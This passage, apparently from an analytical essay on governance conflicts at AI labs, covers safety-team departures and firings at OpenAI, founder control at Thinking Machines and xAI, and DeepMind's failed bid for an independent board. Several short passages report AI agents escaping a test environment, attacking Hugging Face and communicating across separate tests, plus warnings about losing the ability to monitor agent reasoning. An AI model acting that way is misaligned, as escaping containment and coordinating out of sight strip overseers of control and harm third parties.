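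Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff a few days later that he was leaving. As part of a reorganization that accompanied his exit, OpenAI put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He publicly thanked Heidecke and said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and products. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which summarizes Wired's report on the memo, mentions no dispute and includes no reason from Heidecke for leaving.

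A reasonable argument for Chen's plan is that safety researchers who work beside the people building a model can catch problems before the main decisions are final. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* points out that a separate safety team can act as a counterweight to people whose job is to make models more capable. Under the new arrangement, the executive in charge of safety also has research goals to meet. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) places the change in a long line of safety departures and closed teams.

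Heidecke's exit became public just before AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He cannot have left because of the attack, but he could have known about earlier warning signs. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had noticed agents from separate tests communicating with each other as early as May. No public evidence shows that this influenced his decision.

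Two more leaders left the same summer. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, left in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics and reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, left after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, which listed all four exits in August, gives no reason for any of them and quotes no reply from OpenAI about them. It reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly presented the wider leadership changes as a shift in focus, but his quoted remarks are about the chief revenue officer. An unnamed source told Axios that the departures were an overdue clearing out of "underperforming leadership", but it is unclear whether the source was including the safety leaders.

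Axios also cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization", which could have given several people a reason to leave even if none of them had fallen out with management. The evidence so far shows high turnover among safety leaders in 2026, but only Leike's earlier resignation was clearly over safety.

### Three dismissals and two attorneys general

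Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the most open dispute since Leike's resignation. They were less senior than Leike or Heidecke, although Wang had co-led a program on making the case that models are safe.

OpenAI suspected the three of giving an outside safety researcher details of how it designs its models, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story syndicated in Hindustan Times. OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

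Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its AI agents reason. Balesni denied leaking the company's intellectual property and said he thought OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

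OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the full statement. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled.

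Outsiders cannot settle the dispute with what either side has published. Korbak's job required him to talk to METR, but it did not necessarily allow him to share everything he knew. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but people also use them for ordinary privacy. The case resembles Aschenbrenner's in 2024, when OpenAI also accused safety researchers of giving information to outsiders and the researchers said such contact had been normal.

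After losing their jobs, Korbak, Wang and Balesni appealed to the safety committee and two other oversight groups in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and no longer knew what contact with outsiders the company allowed. OpenAI's research leaders, not the committee, replied publicly.

California's attorney general, Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and Delaware's had done so by early November (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). On 16 November Bonta sued both the Foundation and the Group, blaming the Hugging Face attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). Leike had made much the same complaint two and a half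 years earlier.

The suit reportedly alleges public nuisance and unfair business practices, not a breach of the 2025 agreement. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab had found, and that it had published detailed reports on the attack, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

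### How close this comes to a corporate division

For the leaders, these conflicts ended much as they would have in a corporate division. Executives decided how much computing power a safety team received, closed or merged teams, and chose their next leaders. Achiam lost his team but kept a senior title for five months, as can happen at any large company. The nonprofit's control over the board had no visible effect on these decisions.

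OpenAI's safety staff have one possible advantage over most of their counterparts in corporate AI divisions. If they lose an argument with management about a dangerous model, a committee outside management has the authority to stop its release. But the committee's published powers cover models and safety practices, and don't give safety leaders a right to keep their teams or have a dismissal reviewed.

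The committee also depends on the same employees for information. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Not For Private Gain also could not establish whether, before the Hugging Face attack, anyone had told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes. The directors who dismissed Altman had a similar problem in 2023. If the October dismissals have made safety staff afraid to speak, as the three researchers believe, the committee may hear about fewer problems in time to act.

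## Thinking Machines Lab and xAI: labs where a founder decides

OpenAI's directors could remove Sam Altman in November 2023 because he had only one of the board's six votes. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced him as interim chief executive, later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab on terms that reportedly let her outvote her whole board. Elon Musk has comparable power at xAI, the lab behind the Grok chatbot. Both labs lost co-founders in early 2026, and there are no reports of a board vote on any of those exits. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI partway through these departures, so we can compare the same group of leaders with and without a parent company.

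### Murati's vote on the board

In spring 2025 Murati was raising about $2 billion from investors led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Information reported that documents shown to potential investors gave her a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes combined, plus one. With four other directors, for example, she would have five votes to their four, and she would still outvote the others if more directors were added.

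The Information later described this as veto power over decisions such as firing executives, approving their pay and accepting an offer to buy the company. Under the reported formula, Murati could not only block decisions but also pass them even if every other director objected.

Murati probably has the special vote, but the documents show only the proposed terms of a funding round that was still open. The planned valuation rose from $10 billion to about $12 billion by July, so other terms may have changed too. Thinking Machines declined to comment on the reports, and the final terms are not public.

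Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals*, asked several investors about Murati's board vote. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures replied that such a vote defeats the core purpose of a board, which is to govern major decisions. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures thought it could help a founder, because investors gain board seats as a startup raises money and can end up with a majority, which a founder with a vote like Murati's doesn't have to worry about. Garfinkle also relayed a report that the founding team's shares would carry 100 times the votes of standard shares. Those shares could have given Murati's co-founders a say in shareholder votes, but not in board decisions.

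### Two accounts of a firing

On Wednesday, 14 January 2026, Murati told her staff that she had fired Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. One person told The Information that during the meeting Luke Metz, another co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz, an early researcher, announced on the company's Slack that they were quitting. In public, Murati wrote only that the company had parted ways with Zoph and that Soumith Chintala would replace him, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). About an hour later Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that OpenAI had hired Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, all of whom had worked at OpenAI before.

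Murati's post gave no reason for the firing, so her side comes mostly from unnamed people. One said she had told staff that Zoph performed poorly and had been speaking with competitors. According to another report in The Information, she cited "unethical conduct", but it is unclear what she meant.

The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague* reports that, according to The Wall Street Journal's sources, the trouble began in the summer of 2025, when Murati learned that Zoph was in a relationship with a junior colleague who did not report to him. The sources said he returned from a break in July with fewer responsibilities. Two days before the firing, Zoph and two others asked Murati to give him more decision-making power. She responded by asking why he had not been doing his job.

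Zoph, unlike Murati's defenders, spoke on the record. He told the Journal that the company fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving". He said it had never cited his performance or unethical conduct as the reason, and that any suggestion otherwise was "false and defamatory". He added that managers commonly go back to technical work, and that he had taken time off in the winter because of an illness and a death in his family.

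OpenAI backed Zoph. Simo wrote that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks". In a memo to her staff, she said that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns about him, and that he had told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). Simo had just hired him, so she was unlikely to say otherwise.

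The two accounts are partly compatible. If OpenAI had been arranging the move for weeks, Zoph probably was speaking with a competitor while he was chief technology officer. His denial is about the reason the company gave him for the firing, so Murati could still have criticized his work on Monday. The remaining dispute is whether his performance and conduct led to the firing or were only used to justify it afterwards.

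The timing favors Zoph on that narrow point. If the Journal's sources are right, Murati had her complaints in the summer but let him keep his title for another six months. His demand for more authority and his plan to leave came up on the Monday, and she fired him on the Wednesday. This does not show that she invented her complaints, and the reduced role suggests she had some of them well before January. The public evidence does not establish any misconduct by Zoph.

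Metz and Schoenholz may have had other reasons for leaving. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were mostly about money, and that an unclear product direction had frustrated some people. The same person suggested that Simo saw a chance to damage a rival's fundraising, since Thinking Machines was then seeking a $50 billion valuation. Kahn and Goldman add that young labs may struggle to get enough chips.

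Safety does not come up in any of these explanations. Both sides talked to reporters and had reasons to make the other look bad, so an argument over safety would probably have become public.

Several investors told The Information that the news had caught them off guard. A chief executive can usually fire a chief technology officer without a board vote, so Murati may not have needed her special vote to fire Zoph. But that vote meant the other directors could not have overruled her, even if Zoph had persuaded all of them that he should stay.

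She also could not stop other co-founders from leaving. The Decoder reported that two of the lab's six co-founders had gone to OpenAI by the end of the week, and that a third had left for Meta the previous autumn. Zoph left OpenAI again after five months, Field (2026) reported in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*.

### Eleven co-founders leave xAI

Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders. Four of them left before SpaceX bought the lab on 2 February 2026:

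- Kyle Kosic went back to OpenAI.
- Christian Szegedy left in February 2025, according to Briefly's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI company*.
- Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start a venture capital firm, according to SentiSense's *All 11 xAI Founders Left, Elon Musk Rebuilds After Leadership Exodus*.
- Greg Yang stepped down on 20 January 2026 because he had Lyme disease. He thought that pushing himself hard at xAI had weakened his immune system, according to Bloomberg's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026).

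The other seven left within eight weeks of the acquisition:

- Tony Wu, who led work on reasoning and reported directly to Musk, announced his exit on 10 February with a friendly message, The Decoder (2026) reported.
- Jimmy Ba left within a day of Wu and thanked Musk warmly, according to eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*.
- Toby Pohlen left on 26 February, according to AI Directory, which relays TechCrunch's reporting.
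- Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang left in mid-March.
- Manuel Kroiss told people in March that he was going, and Ross Nordeen left on 27 March. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) called them the last two.

Yang's illness is not a leadership conflict, and Babuschkin's decision to start a firm may not reflect one either. The later exits look more like the result of a dispute, mainly because of what Musk said at the time. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reported that he told staff on 11 February that he had reorganized xAI into four areas. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported that on 12 March, the day Zhang announced his departure, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. In saying so, he was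 criticizing the people who had built it with him. SentiSense, a news aggregator, also mentions reported tension over performance demands.

But the acquisition also gave the co-founders a financial reason to leave. SpaceX paid entirely in stock and valued xAI at about $250 billion, according to The Next Web (2026), and SpaceX was preparing to list its shares. eWeek expected more founders to cash in. Someone who was tired of the work could have waited for the deal and then left. What the seven and Musk have said doesn't show whether any of the co-founders did this or whether Musk pushed them out.

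### What changed when SpaceX took over

The acquisition turned xAI from an independent lab into an AI division, but it hardly changed who made the decisions. Musk already controlled both companies. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes the deal as one between entities "under common control". Afterwards Musk was chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of the parent company. A co-founder who lost an argument with him had nobody to appeal to, either before the acquisition or after it.

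According to Fortune (2026), Musk said the purpose of the merger was to build data centers in orbit, not to change xAI's leadership. So the faster rate of exits after the deal is weak evidence that having a parent company causes leaders to leave. The reorganization and the value of the stock explain the increase at least as well.

Public shareholders have gained little control over Musk. He held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before the share sale, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and SpaceX expected him to hold about 82.4% afterwards. Most of his power comes from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. SpaceX counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and planned to use the exemptions from governance requirements that come with this status. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents large shareholders,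 wrote to SpaceX about these arrangements in June. CII (2026) favors one vote per share because it keeps a board accountable to all shareholders.

Musk handled the changes publicly, whereas a parent company would supposedly handle them quietly. He posted the 11 February staff meeting, where he explained the reorganization, on X, his social network. While SpaceX was preparing to sell shares, he also remarked publicly on rebuilding xAI. No disclosure rule required him to post the meeting or make the remark.

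SpaceX's formal disclosures covered much less of this. The company filed confidentially for the share sale on 1 April, five days after Nordeen left, and listed on 12 June, raising $75 billion. Four days later SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the SEC. The group said SpaceX's amended filing of 3 June omitted both the co-founders' departures and Musk's statement that he was rebuilding the lab, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). SpaceX had disclosed only in general terms that it was making "changes in personnel" and "organizational restructurings" connected to its AI work.

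SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had already warned investors about the company, so it was not neutral. It argued that the departures should have made SpaceX consider whether xAI's assets had lost value. That argument is weaker than the $250 billion price suggests. Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX combined their past accounts, and its total assets at the end of March were only $102 billion, so it cannot have been carrying xAI at the price it paid. But SOC's complaint about the missing names doesn't depend on the accounting. An investor who relied on the filing would not have learned that every founder except Musk had left.

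The filing gave much more detail about money. SpaceX's AI segment had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. AI also accounted for about 61% of the company's capital spending in 2025. xAI did not have to publish such figures when it was an independent lab.

SpaceX probably would not have had to explain the exits even if it had been listed earlier, because Item 5.02 does not require companies to say why an officer left.

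### Grok and the question of safety

xAI did have a serious safety problem at the time. In late 2025 and early 2026, users made Grok produce large numbers of sexualized images, including of nearly naked women and children, and the lab came under scrutiny worldwide. xAI said in January that it had added measures to block such images. SpaceX mentioned an Irish investigation among the risks in its filing, according to The Jerusalem Post.

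Wu and Ba left within weeks of this, but only the timing links their exits to the images, and neither man has publicly made the connection. The Decoder wrote that Wu's exit probably had nothing to do with the images because he had thanked Musk in his farewell, but a polite farewell is weak evidence. Vucense, an anonymous website, claims that safety was part of Ba's job, which would make his exit more relevant, but no better source confirms it. Safety was an issue at xAI, but there is no good evidence that it was an issue between Musk and the co-founders who left.

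### What a founder's majority explains

A lab without a parent company can have a board crisis only if its directors can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI and Thinking Machines were both independent when their leaders fell out, but only OpenAI had a board crisis, because Ilya Sutskever could find a majority against Altman. Zoph could not have found one against Murati if she holds the deciding vote that has been reported, and nobody at xAI could have found one against Musk.

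The directors at Thinking Machines and xAI may also have agreed with the founders, in which case a more equal board would have done nothing either. Nobody has reported what the directors thought.

Founder control does not explain how public a conflict becomes. The split at Thinking Machines became public within hours because OpenAI had new hires to announce and people on both sides were talking to reporters. At xAI, the founder himself broadcast the reorganization, after the lab became part of a larger company.

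Control of the board also doesn't protect every founder equally when people leave. Murati needed outside investors for her next round, and Garfinkle notes that investors may insist on more traditional terms if a company performs poorly. Her researchers therefore had some leverage over her, even without votes. Musk's co-founders had less leverage over him. SpaceX raised its $75 billion eleven weeks after the last of them left, though most of the company's value came from its rocket and satellite business.

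A founder's voting majority could help or hurt a safety-minded leader. The founder can delay a risky model even if every investor on the board objects. If the founder wants to release it, the safety leader can argue or resign, but the other directors cannot outvote the founder.

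## DeepMind's bid for an independent board inside Google, 2015 to 2021

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had much less formal power than Murati or Musk, because they gave up their board seats when they sold the lab to Google. From 2015 they tried to regain some of that power by asking for a board that Google would not control. The talks lasted about six years and failed, without a public crisis like OpenAI's.

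The fullest account of the talks is in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, published five years after they ended. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and spoke to about a hundred other people. He admires Hassabis and let him comment on the manuscript, though he promised no changes. But at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Hassabis "didn't like it" when he wrote about the attempts to get out of Google, so Hassabis would probably have told this part of the story differently.

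### What the sale had promised

Hassabis was in a strong position before the sale because others also wanted to buy DeepMind. According to Mallaby, he went to dinner with Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook partly to make Google move faster. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, also tried to buy it, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk had no serious computing power. Google paid £400 million (about $658 million).

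The founders also got a promise of outside oversight. The Information's *News Bulletin* reported on 26 January 2014 that Google was creating an ethics board as part of the purchase. Five years later, The Economist's magazine *1843* described an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" between the two companies. According to 9to5Google's summary of that report, DeepMind, not its parent, would keep control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) it built. But The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) reports that the ethics board itself would own the AGI.

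Either version would be an unusual concession for a buyer to make. But the right as reported would take effect only once DeepMind had built AGI, and researchers disagree about what would count as AGI. Until then, it gave the founders no say over how Google used DeepMind's ordinary research. Google also never made clear who sat on the ethics board or what powers it had.

### One meeting, then a plan for nine directors

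According to Mallaby, DeepMind's safety board met once, in August 2015, at SpaceX's headquarters. A few months later Musk and others founded OpenAI as a rival to Google. It hired several former DeepMind employees and Ilya Sutskever, whom Google tried hard to keep.

Outside oversight was difficult in practice because few people outside the large companies in 2015 knew enough about advanced AI to judge DeepMind's work, and some of those who did could compete with it. Google had reason to be wary of showing them its plans.

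DeepMind's leaders then proposed a more formal body than an advisory board. It would have three directors from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent directors.

If DeepMind's and Alphabet's directors each voted as a block, either side would need two independent directors to reach the five votes needed for a majority, so Hassabis would not have controlled the board. This is some evidence that he and his co-founders wanted a real check on everyone, including themselves. But they had no votes on DeepMind's statutory board at the time, so three seats would still have greatly increased their power.

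The proposal would have worked only if Alphabet had given up its right as owner to remove the independent directors. Otherwise, it could have replaced them whenever it disliked a decision.

Google's 2015 reorganization under a new holding company, Alphabet, seemed to favor the bid because it was meant to let some businesses run more independently. The self-driving car project later became a separate company, Waymo, and Hassabis wanted the same status for DeepMind. People familiar with the effort have said that Alphabet executives, including Ruth Porat, then the finance chief, opposed him, arguing that AI was too strategically important to separate from Google. DeepMind also had no customer but Google, while Waymo could expect many outside customers.

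DeepMind's talks with Google produced a term sheet in 2016. A term sheet lists a deal's main points before lawyers write the contract, and it usually doesn't bind either side to complete the deal. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015, objected that AI was central to Google's products.

This mattered to Pichai because six of the board's nine directors would not have come from Alphabet. If those six had voted together, they could have withheld a technology that Google's search engine or phones needed, or attached conditions to its use, and he would have had to explain the result to Alphabet's shareholders.

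### The $5 billion plan to leave

When Google resisted, DeepMind's leaders planned to leave and wanted $5 billion to do it. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), lawyers and bankers spent three years on the attempt to separate, so the plan was more than a bluff. However, the article draws on Mallaby's book and does not independently confirm this account.

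In 2017, at a retreat in Scotland, DeepMind's leaders told staff that they intended to break away from Google. They planned to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company". No such legal form exists in Britain, but the name resembles "community interest company", a British form for businesses with a social purpose that limits how much money owners can take out. According to The Wall Street Journal's sources, as relayed by The Verge, DeepMind's founders also asked at some point in the talks for a nonprofit's legal structure, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build.

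The leaders later had to withdraw the announcement, which probably weakened them. Their employees now knew the leaders wanted to leave but had failed, and Google knew they had stayed after telling everyone they would go.

### $15 billion over ten years

A second term sheet followed in 2018, this time with $15 billion in funding over ten years. It would have been a good deal for DeepMind. The total was three times the money in the walk-away plan, and the annual $1.5 billion was more than twice the lab's 2019 loss of £477 million (about $660 million).

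That deal also collapsed. The size of the sum suggests that Google was to supply the $15 billion. If so, it would have been paying more for a lab it controlled less. DeepMind's leaders could not force Google to sign because they had only a term sheet, which they could not enforce.

Suleyman, one of DeepMind's three founders, left the company before the talks ended. He went on leave in August 2019 and moved to a policy job at Google that December, several years before he took over Microsoft's AI division.

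In late April 2021, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations had failed, according to Invezz's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (2021). The Wall Street Journal's Parmy Olson broke the story about three weeks later. Google had rejected both a partial spin-out and the nonprofit structure, telling DeepMind that neither made sense given how much Google had spent on the lab.

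DeepMind's work would instead go before an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives, although the founders had asked for directors who did not answer to Google's management. Olson identified the board as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. Such a board can still catch mistakes, and executives from other parts of the company may disagree with the people who want to launch a product. But Pichai could replace or overrule its members, as he could Hassabis.

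DeepMind publicly described its bid for independence as a discussion of "different structures within the Alphabet group" and said it had "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". The statement omitted its leaders' earlier $5 billion plan to leave.

Secrecy suited Google, which did not want rivals to know that its best-known AI researchers might be available, and the founders, who needed Google's goodwill to get a deal. Neither side had to disclose the talks in a public filing. Many employees had known about the talks since 2017, but none of the founders resigned in protest, so the conflict never produced an event that the company had to explain.

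### Why the threat to leave was weak

The founders could resign, but Google owned DeepMind and would have kept its code, trained systems, patents and name. A new lab could have used DeepMind's extensive published work and whatever its researchers remembered, but it would have had to rebuild everything else without copying Google's property.

The staff's employment contracts were another obstacle. Hassabis could not transfer his researchers to a new company, so each of them would have had to resign. Contracts for senior researchers in Britain often include long notice periods and restrictions on joining a competitor or recruiting former colleagues. A few hundred people could not have moved together immediately, and Google could have used the delay to make them better offers one at a time.

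Computing power may have been the hardest thing to replace. DeepMind trained its systems in Google's data centers, partly on chips that Google designed and did not sell. Hassabis understood this dependence, since he had turned Musk down partly for lack of computers, and DeepMind would have faced the same shortage if it had left Google in 2017.

The money would not have lasted long either. Mallaby puts Google's spending on research in London at nearly $1 billion a year. At that rate, Hoffman's pledge would have covered about one year and the whole $5 billion about five. The lab had no outside customers to bring in more.

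Leading AI research then became far more expensive. Mallaby cites leaked documents suggesting that OpenAI needs to raise $660 billion by 2030 before it can break even. An independent DeepMind would probably have needed a rich partner within a few years, as OpenAI did when it turned to Microsoft in 2019. The founders would then have depended on investors instead of Google, perhaps with a better board but under many of the same pressures.

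DeepMind's leaders had found a fifth of the money for their plan and would have had to solve the other problems themselves. They had no offer like the one Microsoft made in November 2023 to hire OpenAI's staff, who could have continued much of their work there because Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology.

### Why Google negotiated anyway

Google could have refused at the start, but it agreed to two term sheets, which suggests that it took the risk of losing people seriously. It had bought DeepMind mainly for its researchers, and owning their old code would have done little to make up for losing them to a competitor. OpenAI's founding showed that a new lab could attract such people, at least individually.

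The founders also became more valuable during the talks. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, which made the lab famous. By 2020 its AlphaFold system could predict protein shapes accurately enough to help biologists, work that later won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Hassabis could have raised money or found a job almost anywhere, even if he could not have rebuilt DeepMind there.

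Google had also made promises about oversight when it bought the lab. Larry Page, who ran Google at the time, was chief executive of Alphabet until December 2019, when Pichai took over that job too. If Google had refused outright in 2015, the founders would have concluded that its promises meant little.

Google also lost little by negotiating. While the talks continued, DeepMind's leaders had a reason to stay, and Google owned everything the lab produced. The delay therefore favored Google, but it may not have been a deliberate tactic. Some executives may have wanted a deal while others did not, which would fit the pattern of term sheets followed by retreats.

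### Google's case for refusing

Google had good reasons to refuse. It had bought DeepMind openly, at a price the founders accepted, and had covered its losses ever since. Few owners would keep funding a company after giving others control of it. Alphabet's directors also had duties to shareholders, who could reasonably have asked what they were getting for $15 billion.

Pichai's argument about products proved factually correct. Language models came to matter for search, advertising and office software, all of which Google sells or depends on. If an outside board had controlled the models when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google might have needed the board's permission to respond. That possibility is a reason to favor the board for someone worried about a race between AI companies, but it was an obvious reason for Google to oppose it.

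The plan also raised a question of accountability, because three independent directors would have held the deciding votes on a technology that the founders expected to change the world, and nobody outside the company could have elected or removed them. The OpenAI board's rushed dismissal of Altman lends this objection some support, since its directors had good intentions and legal independence but lacked skill in governing a large company.

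Google was entitled to keep control of DeepMind and had an interest in doing so, but that doesn't show its executives would use that control safely. The founders' original worry, that a company with shareholders might release dangerous AI because it was profitable, therefore remains unanswered.

### Trust and a seat at the table

According to Mallaby, Hassabis later came to think that trust and a say in decisions protect safety more than governance structures do. An executive whom the chief executive trusts can raise a concern before the company commits to a product, and doesn't need to win a vote. A board meets occasionally and relies on managers to tell it what is going on.

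OpenAI's crisis in 2023 supports him on both points. A nine-member board at DeepMind could also have had to back down if it had blocked something Google badly wanted, because Google would still have owned the data centers and could have hired DeepMind's researchers into other teams.

Hassabis's career after 2021 also fits his argument. When ChatGPT became popular, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. This gave him far more influence over Google's main AI models than he would have had as the head of a half-separate research lab. He would not have been at Google to receive the offer if he had left in 2017 or resigned in protest in 2021.

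But Pichai promoted Hassabis because Google needed to catch up with OpenAI quickly. The new job gave Hassabis more power to build AI, but it is much less clear that it gave him more power to refuse to build or release it. He may be right that an independent board was not so important, but he isn't a neutral judge of that, since someone who asked for one, failed to get it and stayed would naturally come to that view.

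Mallaby offers a more modest defense of staying. He considered whether Hassabis was a hypocrite for warning about AI while making it more powerful, and concluded that things would be no better if Hassabis had left to become a professor of theoretical physics. He thinks the head of a lab has little ability to deliver safety, because making one or two labs safe does not help much if eight others are not. This argument counts against the nine-member board as well as personal influence, since an independent board might have slowed DeepMind down but would have had no authority over OpenAI.

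Hassabis has also used his influence outside Google. Mallaby says Hassabis suggested an international AI safety conference to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and it took place at Bletchley Park in late 2023. Mallaby believes Hassabis prefers to choose his moments and work behind the scenes. He contrasts this approach with that of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who publicly refused to let the Pentagon use his company's AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Mallaby doubts Amodei's refusal made the world safer.

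Hassabis still supports some formal oversight. In 2026 he proposed an industry-wide standards body modeled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Leading labs would at first volunteer to share their models with it up to 30 days before release. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary, supports the proposal but argues that the body also needs a government regulator above it, as FINRA has in the SEC. Some of the critics it quotes think only a complete halt to development would be enough. A rule for every lab would avoid Mallaby's problem of the eight unsafe competitors, which a board for DeepMind alone could not have done. Hassabis's views are therefore fairly consistent if he thinks binding rules should come from outside the company and influence inside it has to be personal.

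### Objections to relying on influence

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes a months-long campaign to hold the lab to its commitment not to support autonomous weapons. The employee asked many senior people to act, including some known for their concern about AI ethics and safety, and nearly all declined. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Google signed a deal in April 2026 that lets the Pentagon use its AI, and several employees have publicly said that they resigned over it.

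This suggests that people with influence may avoid using it when a fight could lose them the trust it depends on. The former employee is a disappointed campaigner and may have judged the others harshly. The others could have objected in private or thought the deal was acceptable. Hassabis may not have lost an argument. In February 2025, when Google revised its published principles to remove a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, he co-wrote the accompanying blog post.

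Outsiders cannot tell which of these is true, and that is a serious weakness of private influence. A board that votes on a dangerous product keeps minutes, and its members can be questioned about them in court, as OpenAI's directors were. But outsiders are unlikely to know whether Hassabis talked Pichai out of a launch, tried and failed, or never tried.

Hassabis's influence also did not prevent a dispute over safety reporting when he was at the height of his power. In August 2025 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" for publishing a safety report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model late, Fortune reported. An internal board might not have got the report out any sooner, but publishing it on time is a fairly small test of whether a trusted leader can get a company to keep its safety commitments.

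Finally, management decides who takes part in decisions. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive in August 2026 and became Google DeepMind's chairman. In Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), an unnamed engineer said the company had been moving reporting lines away from him for some time, though Google denied that power was shifting from London to its California headquarters. An independent director with a fixed term would have kept a vote through such changes. Hassabis's successor inherits his teams, but would have to earn Pichai's trust separately and might not use it to seek the same things.

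## Google's Ethical AI team, 2020 and 2021: a conflict inside a parent that became public

While DeepMind's founders were negotiating privately with Google, another conflict over the company's AI research became public almost immediately. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left after a dispute over a research paper. Google says she resigned, and she says Google fired her. Google fired the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021.

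The team had about a dozen members and was part of Google Brain. It studied the social harms of AI and sometimes got products changed. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that the team helped persuade Google to limit a face-recognition service to public figures, which left business to Microsoft and Amazon. Gebru and Mitchell reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran researcher. Bengio's superiors were Megan Kacholia, a vice president, and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Gebru and Mitchell's positions were therefore closer to Jan Leike's at OpenAI than to that of a division head such as Hassabis.

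### An order to withdraw a paper

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* surveyed known problems with large language models, the kind of AI that now runs chatbots. It covered the energy needed to train them and the biases in bodies of text too large for anyone to check. Gebru wrote it with Mitchell, three other members of the Google team, the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender and one of Bender's students. The paper contained no new experiments, but it dealt with a kind of model that Google already used in its search engine.

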